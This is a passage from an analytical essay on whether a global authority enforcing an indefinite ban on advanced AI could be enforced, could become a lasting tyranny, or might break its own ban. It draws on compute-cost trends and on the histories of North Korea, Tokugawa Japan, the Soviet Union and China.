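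In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett objects that these numbers can't stay small. He starts from an estimate of how much computing the human brain does, and concludes that it should eventually be possible to train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The claim is about what some future method could achieve, and nobody knew of such a method then. DeepSeek-R1 took more than 10²⁴ operations to train, and it could not do nearly all the work of officials and researchers.

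His figure happens to equal the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. The draft lets people keep sixteen H100s unmonitored. At half their rated speed, those chips would need almost four years to perform that many operations. If better algorithms cut the number of operations needed to a third of the previous year's level each year, after four years the same chips would need about 18 days.

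Sources disagree about how fast costs fall. Barnett wrote in 2023 that the price of computing had halved every two to three years since 1945, and that the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition halved about every nine months, though he warned that the second figure was very uncertain. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of three each year, which is slightly faster and equals a halving every seven and a half months. For hardware, Finnveden and colleagues give a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, which means costs halve every four years at the slow end and every 14 months at the fast end.

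The table shows what these rates imply if training an advanced AI costs $10 billion when a ban begins. Both that cost and the $1 million target, which represents a small group's budget, are invented.

| What keeps improving | Yearly fall in cost | Years until training costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms threefold a year, hardware at the fast end | 5.3-fold | 6 |
| Both, at Barnett's 2023 rates | 3.3-fold | 8 |
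| Algorithms threefold a year, no progress in hardware | 3-fold | 8 |
| Hardware only, at the fast end | 1.8-fold | 16 |
| Hardware only, at the slow end | 1.2-fold | 51 |
| Algorithms by a tenth a year, no progress in hardware | 1.1-fold | 97 |

Freezing chip technology would achieve very little if research on algorithms continued at its recent pace. Barnett thinks that even if a ban made computing hardware about ten times as expensive, hardware progress alone could cancel the increase within a decade. With algorithms improving threefold a year, it would take about two years.

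Whether a long ban succeeds therefore depends mainly on whether it can slow research. Barnett doubts that it can, because small experiments and public papers seem to produce most of the progress in algorithms. Stopping this research would take an "unprecedented global monitoring apparatus" and a police force that suppressed what most people regard as free speech. An algorithm is much easier to smuggle than a chip because it can fit in an email.

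But the recent rates come from years when companies paid thousands of people to improve algorithms and gave them huge data centres for experiments. A ban would end most of those jobs and experiments. If many improvements can be confirmed only in large training runs, banning those runs would slow research even without censorship. If small experiments are enough, as Barnett suggests, hobbyists could continue the research, though probably more slowly than well-paid teams. Nobody has measured how fast algorithms would improve under a ban, so the last row of the table is no less plausible than the first.

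### When a human police force would be enough

People can do all the necessary surveillance if training advanced AI still takes thousands of chips, the authority controls the few factories that can make them, and it knows where the existing chips are. If algorithms improve slowly, training would keep requiring that many chips for decades. The authority would then need inspectors and some investigators, but not the police state Barnett describes.

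Once five people can train an advanced AI with equipment that fits in a garage, even 45 million secret police would probably fail to enforce a ban. A regime can survive while some of its opponents escape its notice, but one successful project might end the ban, since the group could easily copy its AI. If the police stop 99% of attempts, they have about a 90% chance of stopping all of ten large laboratories, but about ten of a thousand small groups will succeed.

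East Germany's border suggests that doing better than 99% would be hard. According to Lichter and colleagues, about 0.1% of the population left each year between 1962 and 1988, and 6% to 7% of them crossed illegally. So roughly a thousand people a year got past a fortified border where soldiers had orders to shoot. An AI project would take longer than an escape and need a lot of electricity, so the police would have more chances to notice it, especially with help from current AI.

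A police state staffed by people would be most useful for enforcing the ban between these extremes, when a project needs several dozen specialists or a few hundred chips. Inspectors might overlook a cluster that small, but the group would have a good chance of including an informer. If this stage begins when training costs $100 million and ends when it costs $1 million, it would last about four years at Barnett's 2023 rates. If a ban held progress to 10% a year, the stage would last almost fifty years.

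The police might remain long after they were no longer needed to enforce the ban. In January 1983, when East Germany was short of money, Mielke ordered that the Stasi's staff should generally not exceed its size at the end of February, but it kept growing for another four years.

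## Regimes that lasted for generations without AI

A few regimes have outlived everyone who founded them, and most or all of their history came before AI was useful to police. They are the hardest cases for the fourth premise, that only advanced AI removes the weaknesses of autocracy well enough.

| Regime | Years in power by 2026 | Rulers | Average time per ruler | Totalitarian control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
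| North Korea | 78, still in power | 3 | 26 years | Nearly complete for decades, loosened in the 1990s, partly restored |
| Tokugawa Japan | 265 | 15 | 18 years | Never attempted |
| Soviet Union | 74 | 7 | 11 years | Softened after 1953 |
| Communist China | 77, still in power | 6 | 13 years | Softened after 1976, tightened under Xi |

### North Korea

Kim Il-sung founded North Korea in 1948 with Soviet backing, and his son and grandson have ruled it since his death. Outsiders have often expected it to collapse. Byman and Lind, in *Pyongyang's Survival Strategy* (2010), write that in 1997 a team of American officials and outside experts predicted that the regime would last no more than five years. A famine had just killed more than a million people.

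Kim Il-sung chose his son Kim Jong-il as his successor early enough to give him fourteen years to build a following and move against possible opponents. Propaganda also presented the nation as a family with Kim Il-sung as its parent, which made a blood relative the natural heir. Byman and Lind warned in 2010 that Kim Jong-il had made no such preparations, and that the regime might collapse if he died suddenly. He died the next year, and Kim Jong Un, then in his late twenties, took over without a visible struggle. Greitens's *Why North Korea Survives* (Persuasion, 2024) mentions newer analysis suggesting that Kim Jong-il had begun to create a friendly elite several years earlier. If so, foreign experts missed it, and their other reports about the inner circle also deserve some caution.

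Two successful handovers would not be unusual. If each had the same 87% chance of success as handovers after a dictator's death in office since 1946, about three regimes in four would get through both.

Family rule also gives each new ruler rivals. Kim Jong-il had given sensitive posts to his brother-in-law, Jang Song-thaek. Kim Jong Un ordered Jang's execution in 2013, and in 2017 North Korean agents apparently arranged the murder of Kim's half-brother in Malaysia.

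The next handover may already be under way. In September 2026 South Korea's intelligence service told lawmakers that Kim had effectively chosen his daughter Ju Ae, thought to be 13, as his heir, according to International Business Times' *Kim Jong Un's Daughter Ju Ae Emerges as North Korea's Likely Heir*. Some lawmakers were not convinced. Mediafax's *Spionajul din Seul* reports that other observers think Kim, at 42, is too young to name an heir and could weaken himself by doing so. This is the crown-prince problem, but a child heir is fairly safe, and the 29-year age gap between them is larger than the average between ruler and heir under primogeniture in medieval Europe. Officials who gather around her are more likely to threaten him. The Korea Herald's *N. Korean leader believed to have child younger than his known daughter* (2026) reports that the same service believes there is another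 child, whose sex it doesn't know. If that child is a boy and Kim later prefers him, everyone who has backed Ju Ae will have reason to be afraid.

To keep its elites loyal, the North Korean regime sorts families into three hereditary classes (core, wavering and hostile), largely by what their ancestors did under Japanese rule and in the Korean War. Class affects where people live, what work they do and how much they eat. It is hard for a family to move up, and one disloyal relative can lower the whole family's class. The core class therefore has a lot to lose from a new government. The group that Kim has to satisfy is much smaller, between 200 and 5,000 people by Byman and Lind's estimate. Its members get housing in the capital, access to special shops, imported luxuries and posts in companies that earn foreign currency.

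The North Korean regime backs up its rewards with force. When Byman and Lind wrote, a guard of about 50,000 men with its own tanks and aircraft protected the ruler from the rest of the army, and several security agencies reported to him separately. According to Greitens, Kim Jong-il still reportedly faced an attempted military coup and attempts on his life. His son, Kim Jong-un, moved power from the army back to the party.

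Every North Korean belongs to a neighbourhood unit of thirty to fifty families, where an official, usually a middle-aged woman, watches for improper behaviour. A world government that copied this system would need about 51 million such officials, assuming four people per family and forty families per unit. That is close to the size of a Stasi scaled up to the world's population, though neighbours cost less than secret policemen.

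Byman and Lind describe how the regime designed its surveillance agencies to keep the ruler informed, but outsiders don't know what the agencies tell him, so it is hard to judge how well this works. In 2009 the government carried out a currency reform that wiped out many people's savings and provoked a public outcry, which suggests that it had misjudged the reaction. South Korean media reported that it then executed the finance official responsible, which would presumably make his successors more reluctant to admit mistakes.

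Lankov writes in *The Mystery of North Korea* that the country achieved a degree of control almost unmatched in history, but that this order began to break down after thirty to thirty-five years. The famine weakened totalitarian control more than it weakened the regime. The regime fed the capital and the army first, the classes it trusted least suffered most, and nobody revolted. But people survived by trading, and hungry border guards took bribes, so smugglers were able to bring in South Korean films that showed how much richer the South was.

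Kim Jong Un has reversed part of this loss of control. Greitens reports that he brought markets under state regulation and taxation, and closed the border during the Covid pandemic. Facial recognition in Chinese cities made it harder for North Koreans to escape through China. Baek (2025), in *Digital Architecture of Control*, finds that the regime has also digitised its own surveillance. North Korea before about 2010 is thus a fair test of a police state without AI, and its control was slipping then. The regime regained some control later, when it and China had better technology.

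Foreign aid also helped North Korea's regime. Byman and Lind estimate that its nuclear threats had brought in more than $6 billion in aid since the late 1990s. Over about twelve years, that is $500 million a year, which is only 2.5% of an economy of roughly $20 billion but equals $100,000 a year for each of 5,000 elite supporters. Much of the aid was food and fuel, but it freed money that Kim could spend on gifts such as watches and cars. China supplied another 50,000 tons of oil a month. A world government would have no outside donor to rescue it from its own economic failures, but it would also have no rival state next door, as North Korea does in South Korea.

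### Tokugawa Japan

The Tokugawa family ruled Japan for more than three times as long as the Kims have ruled North Korea so far. Tokugawa Ieyasu became shogun, Japan's military ruler, in 1603, after more than a century of civil war, and his family held the office until 1868. Emperors continued to reign in Kyoto but had almost no power. No coup removed any of the first fourteen shoguns. If regimes had an 87% chance of surviving each handover, only about one in seven would survive fourteen.

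Ieyasu retired as shogun after two years and gave the title to his son while he himself was still alive to enforce the choice. According to the traditional account, he later insisted that his elder grandson should inherit, although the boys' parents preferred the younger one. He also founded three junior branches of the family that could provide an heir if the main line died out. The main line ended in 1716, when a six-year-old shogun died, and one of the branches supplied a capable adult, Yoshimune. Senior councillors governed when a shogun was too young, ill or uninterested.

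Caplan argues on Econlib that hereditary rulers face the least pressure to be ruthless and are the most likely to give up power peacefully. His main worry is that weak heirs become figureheads for whoever wins the contest to advise them. Several shoguns were such figureheads, and the regime survived them without much trouble. The last shogun, Yoshinobu, resigned in 1867. His supporters fought on for a time, but he submitted and lived until 1913. The Kims fit Caplan's account much less well, since the third-generation ruler has executed his own relatives.

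About 260 lords ruled their own domains under the shogun, and any alliance of the larger ones could have threatened him. From 1635 he required lords to spend alternate years in Edo, now Tokyo, and to leave their wives and heirs there as hostages when they went home. A lord also had to pay for two households and for long processions between them, which left less to spend on soldiers. Lords needed permission to marry or repair a castle, and inspectors reported on them and on the shogun's own officials. In Boix and Svolik's model, taking hostages makes a failed revolt worse for the rebel, so the ruler can pay less for loyalty.

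In 1721 the shogun Yoshimune set out a locked box in Edo where commoners could leave petitions for him to read himself. A town doctor's suggestion led to a free hospital for the poor the following year. But petitioners had to sign their names, which must have discouraged complaints about powerful people.

The Tokugawa regime limited both weapons and contact with foreigners. Japanese armies had used guns on a large scale in the sixteenth century, but the Tokugawa licensed gunsmiths and had little reason to improve guns during two centuries of peace. Many villagers still kept muskets to drive off wild boar. From the 1630s the government forbade Japanese people to go abroad and confined European trade to the Dutch at Nagasaki. Chinese merchants also traded there, and a few domains dealt with Korea, the Ryukyu Islands and the Ainu in the north.

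The Tokugawa shogunate was not totalitarian. The shogun and his direct retainers held only about a quarter of Japan's farmland, measured by yield. Elsewhere, lords collected their own taxes, made their own laws and kept their own soldiers. Most villages managed their own affairs as long as they paid their taxes. Censors restricted books and plays, but the shogunate did not try to make every peasant believe in its rule.

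Christianity was the exception. The Tokugawa government tortured and killed Christians, made households register with Buddhist temples and held groups of about five households responsible for each other. Yet in 1865 a group of villagers told a French priest in Nagasaki that they shared his faith, which their families had kept in secret for more than two centuries. Their survival did the Tokugawa little harm, but an authority policing AI would have more to fear from a hidden group that had preserved its knowledge of the technology.

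In July 1853 Matthew Perry led American warships into Edo Bay and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogun's government had no navy that could match his steamships. Its chief councillor asked the lords for advice, which gave them a voice in national policy. The government then signed treaties that many samurai thought humiliating. In 1862 it relaxed the attendance rules so that lords could spend more on coastal defence, and the hostages went home. Four years later several domains refused to join its campaign against the rebellious domain of Chōshū, and the campaign failed. Chōshū and its ally Satsuma, equipped with modern Western weapons, defeated the shogun's army in January 1868.

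Domestic problems also contributed to the Tokugawa government's fall. It was short of money, famine had led to riots in the 1830s, and rival factions had quarrelled over the succession in 1858. But its system for controlling the lords had worked for over two centuries until the American ships arrived, and the government then dismantled part of that system. A world government that held back a technology everywhere would face no foreign power that had developed it. Still, a 50% chance of lasting 265 years implies a yearly risk of collapse of about 0.26%, nearly four times the 0.07% required for the same chance of lasting a thousand years.

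### The Soviet Union and China

The Soviet and Chinese Communist Parties held power without a ruling family. Both outlived their founders and became less repressive under leaders the founders had not chosen. The Soviet party had no routine for replacing aging leaders, and Leonid Brezhnev and his first two successors all died in office within 28 months, between 1982 and 1985. China's party pushed its elders into retirement and changed its leader on schedule in 2002 and 2012, but Xi Jinping has since abandoned that practice.

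The two parties kept their armies loyal in much the same way. According to Levitsky and Way's *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* (2022), both built new armies led by party members and placed political officers at every level. By their account, the Soviet KGB also used roughly 11 million informers, about one for every 26 people at the Soviet Union's final population. The same ratio applied to the world's population would mean over 300 million informers. The small number of Soviet secret police therefore understates how many people watched the population.

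Such control took many lives. The Soviet authorities recorded about 680,000 political executions in 1937 and 1938 alone. Neither the Soviet nor the Chinese Communist Party had a good remedy for false information, as the famines under Stalin and Mao showed.

The two regimes differed most in 1989, when the Chinese leadership sent the army against protesters. Soviet leaders struggled to get their forces to do the same over the next two years. Levitsky and Way attribute much of China's unity to the "elders", veterans of the revolution who saw the protests as a fight for survival. The Soviet Union's revolutionary generation had already died, and Levitsky and Way cite an unpublished study which finds that violent repression of protests there fell sharply in the mid-1960s.

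But this compares regimes of different ages. Communist China was 40 in 1989. When the Soviet regime was about that old, it crushed a revolution in Hungary in 1956 and shot strikers in the Russian city of Novocherkassk in 1962. Communist China has now lasted longer than the Soviet Union, whose final age it passed in 2023, and its founding generation is gone too. China has grown much richer than the Soviet Union did, which may matter more than how many veterans are still alive.

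Scholars agree that China has become more repressive under Xi but disagree about what to call the regime. Pei places it nearer to totalitarianism, and Carl Minzner argued in *End of an Era* (2018) that China's leaders were dismantling the political norms of the reform period. Levitsky and Way note that the party has improved its surveillance and that civil society is much weaker in China than in many equally developed countries. Byman and Lind describe a test from the political scientist Mark Thompson. In a "post-totalitarian" regime, disloyal people may lose a job or a university place but don't usually face death or a labour camp, so organised dissent becomes thinkable.

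By that test, most of China has not returned to rule like Mao's. People choose their jobs, run businesses and travel abroad, although organising against the party can lead to prison. The Uyghurs of Xinjiang have lived under something much closer to totalitarian rule since about 2017, with mass detention and attempts to change their beliefs. A commenter on *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?* points to the use of facial tracking and gait analysis against Uyghurs. Xi's China shows that a softened regime can harden again, but it did so with the help of current AI.

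### Why revolutionary regimes last longer

Levitsky and Way trace the durability of both parties to how they took power. In a social revolution, as they define it, a mass movement from outside the state overthrows the old regime by force, the old army and police collapse, and the new rulers try to transform society. They count twenty regimes that came from such revolutions since 1900, while their list of autocracies has 355 entries. Revolutionary regimes lasted nearly three times as long as the others on average. The World's *Revolutions and lasting change* (2020) gives averages of almost 40 years for revolutionary regimes and 15 years for the others.

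Of the revolutionary regimes, 71% survived for thirty years or more, compared with 19% of the rest. A constant yearly risk of collapse of 1.1% would produce the first figure, and 5.4% the second. But at 1.1%, half of all revolutionary regimes would fall within about 61 years, and only one in about 90,000 would last a thousand. The 71% excludes the revolutionary governments in Finland in 1918 and Hungary in 1919, which fell within five months. Including them would lower the figure to about 64%, based on the dates that Levitsky and Way list.

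Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue that revolutionary regimes last because they make enemies. Radical policies such as seizing land provoke civil war or invasion, and seventeen of the twenty revolutions led to one or the other. Some regimes lost and disappeared. Those that won came out of the fighting with a united leadership, a strong and loyal army, and no organised rivals. Soldiers overthrew only two of the twenty regimes. In Democracy Paradox's *Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way on the Durable Authoritarianism of Revolutionary Regimes* (2022), Way says that leaders such as Lenin and Mao ended up with strong institutions because they were reckless enough to take on powerful enemies. Revolutionaries who compromised, as in Bolivia, avoided a dangerous war but built weaker regimes.

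These advantages fade at different speeds. According to Levitsky and Way, unity at the top weakens first, as the threat recedes and the founders die. The willingness to shoot crowds probably also declines. Surveillance and the weakness of independent organisations last much longer. Caplan's simpler explanation for the decline, given on Econlib, is that revolutions bring bloodthirsty believers to power, whereas established regimes attract cautious careerists, who greatly outnumber the believers after two generations.

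A few famous cases account for much of the finding that revolutionary regimes last longer. *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) repeated its analysis after removing the longest-lived revolutionary regimes one by one. The effect remained statistically significant even with six regimes removed. But when the analysis also controlled for whether a party, an army, a monarch or a single strongman ruled, the effect was no longer significant once Mexico, the Soviet Union, China and Vietnam were removed. This second test may be too strict, because revolutions often create the ruling parties it controls for, and removing only the longest-lived regimes would weaken almost any effect. Revolutionary origins seem to help regimes last, but there are too few cases to say precisely how much.

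Lachapelle and colleagues leave North Korea out of their twenty revolutionary regimes and count it as one only to check their results. A regime installed by a foreign power can evidently acquire similar strengths. North Korea may have done so because the Korean War gave it a large army and a lasting enemy.

An AI-prevention authority created by treaty would have almost the opposite origins. Existing governments would negotiate its creation and keep their own armies, courts and parliaments. Its officials would not have fought a war together, and any soldiers it used would probably depend on their own countries for their careers. A faction that captured the authority would gain its inspectors and legal powers but none of the three strengths that Levitsky and Way describe.

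An authority enforcing a ban on AI could later acquire the strengths that made revolutionary regimes last. Victory in the wars that Barnett thinks a long ban might require would give it an experienced army and destroy its strongest rivals. Or a mass movement might seize power after an AI disaster, with a doctrine, an enemy and followers who had risked their lives. That would be a real revolution, and the resulting regime might be as durable as the Soviet Union. Revolutionary unity fades as the enemy recedes, but this regime could claim for centuries that someone was secretly building a dangerous AI, and people might have no way to check.

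### Remedies that undermine each other

Stalin's purges show how a remedy for one weakness can worsen another. Before the German invasion in June 1941, he dismissed warnings of an attack and, as Levitsky and Way recount, ordered the army to dismantle its defences. Several days after the invasion, he withdrew to his country house. One account says that when a few colleagues came uninvited, they found him slumped in an armchair in the dark, apparently expecting arrest. They left him in charge. The purges had contributed to the disaster by making honest advice dangerous, but they had also left nobody willing to take advantage of it.

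A ruler can gain very little from reducing one danger if doing so increases another. Suppose, for illustration, that a regime faces a yearly risk of 1% from coups, 1% from uprisings and 1% from failed successions. Purges halve the risk of a coup, but frightened officials stop reporting unrest, so the risk from uprisings rises to 1.4%. The total falls only from 3% to 2.9%. Even if the ruler eliminated two of the three dangers, the third would almost certainly end the regime within a thousand years.

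Succession produces a similar conflict, because an heir strong enough to hold the regime together is also a threat to the ruler. Ieyasu avoided the problem by giving his son the title while keeping the power himself, but this depended on his son accepting the arrangement for eleven years.

Feeding people can also conflict with controlling them. North Korea's markets kept many people alive when the state could not, but traders no longer depended on the state for food. Kim Jong Un gained money and information when he brought the markets under control, but he also became responsible when they failed.

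Some trade-offs between keeping power and staying strong would disappear under a world government. Byman and Lind think North Korea's army would fight badly because its commanders owe their posts to loyalty and its units are discouraged from communicating. That would hardly matter to a government with no foreign army to fight, nor could isolation leave it behind its neighbours, as it left the Tokugawa. But a ruler who depends on people would still need advisers who dared to contradict him but not to overthrow him. Advanced AI might give him honest answers without creating another ambitious minister. That is a better argument for the fourth premise than the claim that human methods never work, because each of them has worked somewhere.

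### The regimes that used the same methods and fell

Choosing cases because they lasted makes their methods look more effective than they are. In Japan, Toyotomi Hideyoshi ruled shortly before the Tokugawa and, like them, took hostages from the lords. He also confiscated weapons from the peasants. He named his nephew as heir, but after Hideyoshi had a son, he forced the nephew to kill himself. When Hideyoshi died in 1598, his son was five. Tokugawa Ieyasu, one of the guardians who had sworn to protect the boy, defeated his rivals two years later and took control of the country.

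Byman and Lind's own evidence supports the same point. Their account of North Korea drew on examples from Arab autocracies that used relatives, rival forces and rewards to stay in power. Their article appeared in the summer of 2010, and by the end of 2011 the rulers of Tunisia, Egypt and Libya had fallen. Syria's Assad regime, which had passed from father to son, survived a long civil war but collapsed in December 2024. Foreign air power helped decide the war in Libya, but Tunisia's ruler fled after less than a month of protests.

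Byman and Lind also acknowledge that cause and effect may run the other way. A government must already be strong to put an informer in every workplace, so the informers may be more a sign of its strength than a source of it. A weak government that copied North Korea's institutions might not get the same results.

Luck explains some of the long survivals, but not all. If all 355 autocracies on Levitsky and Way's list had faced a 5% risk of collapse each year and enough time had passed, about eight would have lasted as long as the Soviet Union by chance alone. At the same risk, a regime would have about one chance in 800,000 of lasting as long as the Tokugawa did. The Tokugawa regime must have been much sturdier than the average modern autocracy, but it left most of daily life to lords and villages.

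## A world authority that must keep its own ban

The Tokugawa shogunate lasted a long time while letting lords and villages run most of their own affairs. An AI-prevention authority would probably start similarly, with inspectors and a few legal powers, while its member states kept their own laws and armies. If it later became a tyranny, its size would protect it from some dangers that earlier dictatorships faced but make others worse.

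### What changes at world scale

A world tyranny would have no foreign conqueror to fear and no freer country for its officials to envy, so it would escape Caplan's dilemma between isolation and weakness. An essay on world government from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, gives the same two reasons for thinking such a regime could outlast any before it, and adds that nobody could emigrate. Rebels would have no friendly state to arm or shelter them. The ruler could also send soldiers from another continent who didn't speak the crowd's language, which might make refusals like the one in Leipzig rarer.

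A world ruler would get slightly less accurate reports than a ruler of China, because the reports would pass through more layers of officials. If each official supervises ten others, a hierarchy that covers the whole world needs less than one layer more than a hierarchy that covers China. If each layer passes on 90% of the truth, adding a seventh layer cuts what reaches the ruler from 53% to 48%. Losing outside information would probably do more harm. Economists can check a country's trade figures against those of its trading partners, and exiles can publish what newspapers at home leave out, but neither check would exist under a world government.

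As long as the member states kept their own governments, the authority would also depend on what those governments chose to reveal. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites, but it missed a large secret weapons programme, part of which was in other buildings at a site its inspectors visited.

A world authority differs most from a single-country regime in how easily its members can defect. An officer who joins a coup has to win over other officers, whereas a member state that leaves already has a government, a tax system and an army. The Soviet republics had little more than governments and borders in 1991, and that was enough for them to leave. Some members of a world authority would also have nuclear weapons. In Boix and Svolik's model, if governing takes 60% of all power, the authority fails once members with more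 than 40% leave. The United States and China together produce a little over 40% of world output, so by this crude measure they could end the authority by leaving together.

The authority could remove this danger by disarming its members, if they let it or it won the wars that followed. But it would then need its own world army, whose generals could overthrow it.

### A council with rotating offices

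The authority may never have a single ruler. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would form an Executive Council that could later admit other powerful states. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can change the agreement quickly. When governments hold the seats, one leader's death doesn't leave the council without a head, and the chair can rotate among members on fixed dates.

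International bodies change their leaders peacefully, but offices such as UN secretary-general have too little power for many people to fight a war over them. Dictatorships that rotated a powerful office are better evidence. Five generals served in turn as president of Brazil between 1964 and 1985. Amorim Neto and Acácio argue in *Presidential Term Limits as a Credible-Commitment Mechanism* that limited terms reconciled two rival factions in the armed forces and so helped the regime last. Rotation did less to keep the regime harsh. Repression was worst under Emílio Médici, and his successor, Ernesto Geisel, began to relax it slowly after taking office in 1974.

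Yugoslavia came closer to a council of states. After its ruler, Josip Broz Tito, died in 1980, the chair of an eight-member presidency passed each year to the next republic or province. This worked for about a decade. But by 1989 the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević had helped allies to power in Montenegro and in Serbia's two provinces, so Serbia and his allies held four of the eight seats. In May 1991 they blocked the Croatian member, Stjepan Mesić, from taking his turn. Croatia and Slovenia had declared independence and fighting had begun by the time European mediators got Mesić into office on 1 July, and a world council would have no outside mediators to help it out of such a deadlock.

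Rotation prevents a personal dictatorship like Stalin's only while the other members can make the chairman leave. It doesn't stop the members from jointly oppressing everyone else, as Brazil's generals did. A tyrannical council might even outlast a personal dictator because it has less trouble with succession.

Whether a council becomes tyrannical depends partly on who sits on it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note about a joint project to build AGI, argues that shared control makes autocracy less likely, because if one government becomes more authoritarian, the others can oppose it. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project. An AI ban can't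 be limited to democracies, because it needs China to take part.

Even a small yearly risk of capture adds up. A democratic world government with a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year would have a 63% chance of becoming one within a century. The Cato Institute, which uses this example, puts the risk at 37%, but that is the chance that the government would stay democratic (0.99¹⁰⁰). The 1% is only an illustration, but the real risk would have to be far lower before anyone could ignore it.

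### Why the authority might build the AI it forbids

The argument that the enforcer of a ban on advanced AI could not become a lasting tyranny assumes that the enforcer would lack advanced AI, but no organisation would be better placed to build it. The authority faces what political scientists call a commitment problem, which arises when someone makes a promise that they will later have reason to break and nobody can enforce.

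1. A tyranny without advanced AI is in danger from succession, elite defection and false information.
2. Its rulers would lose their power, and perhaps their lives, if it fell.
3. They believe that advanced AI would remove much of the danger.
4. They control the chips, employ the experts and decide whom to inspect.
5. Nobody stronger can punish them for breaking the ban.
6. So they will probably build advanced AI sooner or later.

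The less secure rulers are, the more tempted they will be to break the ban. Suppose a ruler cares only about still being in power in ten years. He thinks that building advanced AI would give him a 70% chance, and that otherwise his colleagues would find out and revolt or the AI would turn on him. If his yearly risk of losing power without AI is 5%, he has a 60% chance of lasting the ten years, so he gains by breaking the ban. If the risk is 2%, he has an 82% chance and does better to keep the ban. The table gives the yearly risk at which he would be indifferent between keeping the ban and breaking it.

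| Ruler's estimate of his chance of lasting ten years if he builds AI | Yearly risk above which he gains by building it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1% |
| 70% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 21% |

The weaknesses of tyranny are reassuring only if a regime that is likely to fall would still refuse to build the AI that might save it. An insecure regime would probably fall without AI, which gives it the strongest motive to break its ban. A very secure regime has little reason to break the ban, but it might last for centuries without AI.

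Many successive rulers would also have to keep the ban. If each had only a 5% chance of breaking it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 23% over five rulers and 92% over fifty rulers spanning a thousand years.

The authority could break its own ban quickly if it had kept the chips. A centre with 100,000 H100s running at half speed could perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that the MIRI draft allows for training any new system, in under six hours. In a month it could perform about 130 times as many. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the chips might leave too little time to stop a country that broke the agreement. There might also be too little time to stop the authority's own leaders. However, nobody knows how many operations advanced AI would take, and after a long ban on research the authority would have to start from old algorithms.

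A ruler might break the ban without thinking of it as cheating. To judge how dangerous a hidden project could be, the authority might want to try the same methods in a small project of its own. It might also come to believe that someone else was about to succeed. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to compare the risk from a covert project with the risk of "nullifying the agreement and building ASI [artificial superintelligence] themselves".

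Even ending the ban as planned could give the authority advanced AI. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for lifting the ban might be a cautious AI project under global monitoring. The authority might then supervise the only project allowed to build advanced AI. Forethought argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it, if AI then improved fast enough to give the project a decisive advantage over everyone else.

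Governments have broken bans that they helped to run. The Soviet Union was one of the three depositaries of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, but it secretly expanded its own programme until tens of thousands of people worked on it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. The Tokugawa had forbidden the building of large ships since the early seventeenth century, but they openly lifted the ban within months of Perry's arrival. On the other hand, the United States gave up its biological weapons before the convention existed, when it had plenty of other weapons and little use for these.

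### What might hold the authority to its ban

Rulers may be as afraid of advanced AI as everyone else. An authority founded on the belief that superintelligence would kill everybody would presumably recruit people who shared that belief. A ruler who thought he had a 10% chance of surviving an attempt to build superintelligence would gain from trying only if he already expected to lose power within a few years. The table understates the deterrent, because it treats human extinction as no worse for him than losing power.

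However, the fear would have to outlive the founders, and revolutionary beliefs have usually faded within two generations. It might also fade for good reasons, since most supporters of a pause want to give researchers time to learn how to make AI safe. If the authority's scientists told a frightened ruler in private that they had succeeded, he would have reason to believe them whether or not it was true, and engineers can tell a ruler what he wants to hear just as farm officials can.

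Rivals inside the authority are a better safeguard. An AI that obeyed one member of a council would threaten all the others, so each would have a strong reason to make sure no other member was building one. The United States and China wouldn't need to trust each other for this to work. But it could fail if they agreed to build an AI together and share control of the world, or if each suspected the other of cheating and started its own project in self-defence.

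Rivals also do less to protect the ban as the authority becomes more tyrannical. A ruler whose allies can still remove him has the most to gain from AI, but those allies are watching him. A ruler like Stalin after the purges could order a secret project with little fear of his colleagues. He would have less need of AI to protect himself, but he would still grow old, and he might want an AI to carry on his aims after his death.

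Secret development may also be detectable. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would put special-purpose hardware in data centres and build a separate centre that all sides had checked. Computers there could test each side's records without revealing its secrets. Checking AI in mobile devices such as weapons would be much harder, because armies don't want foreign inspectors to examine their equipment.

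In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency found that samples from North Korea didn't match the country's account of how much plutonium it had produced. The discovery mattered because the agency reported to governments that North Korea didn't control. In a world tyranny, the inspectors would work for the person they were supposed to catch. The outside world learned much of what it knew about the Soviet biological weapons programme from a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, but informants in a world tyranny would have no other country to defect to.

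A tyranny might not bother with secrecy at all. It could announce that circumstances had changed and repeal the ban.

Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would be more reliable than any of these safeguards, since rebuilding might take a decade or more. But a ruler with a 5% yearly risk of losing power has a 60% chance of lasting a decade. The delay gives other people time to stop him, if any are still able to. An authority is therefore most likely to go without advanced AI while independent governments can still limit its power, which is also when it is least likely to be a tyranny.

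### What could follow its fall

If the authority kept its ban and then fell, its subjects would not necessarily be free. More than half of the autocratic regimes that collapsed between 1946 and 2010 gave way to another autocracy. Suppose a world government has a 1% chance of becoming a tyranny each year, as in the Cato Institute's example, and each tyranny has a 5% chance of falling each year. If half of those falls only bring a new tyranny, a world under tyranny has a 2.5% chance of returning to freedom each year. In the long run, the world would spend two-sevenths of its time under tyranny, although the average regime would last only twenty years. Over a thousand years, that would be nearly three centuries of tyranny, even without lock-in.

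The authority could also break apart in a war between its members. Whoever held the territory around the monitored data centres would get the chips. When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, its nuclear weapons were spread over Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The last three had given theirs up by 1996, with substantial American funding and diplomacy. After a world government fell, there would be no outside power to pay for a settlement, and the successor states might be reluctant to give up their chips because Russia later invaded Ukraine.

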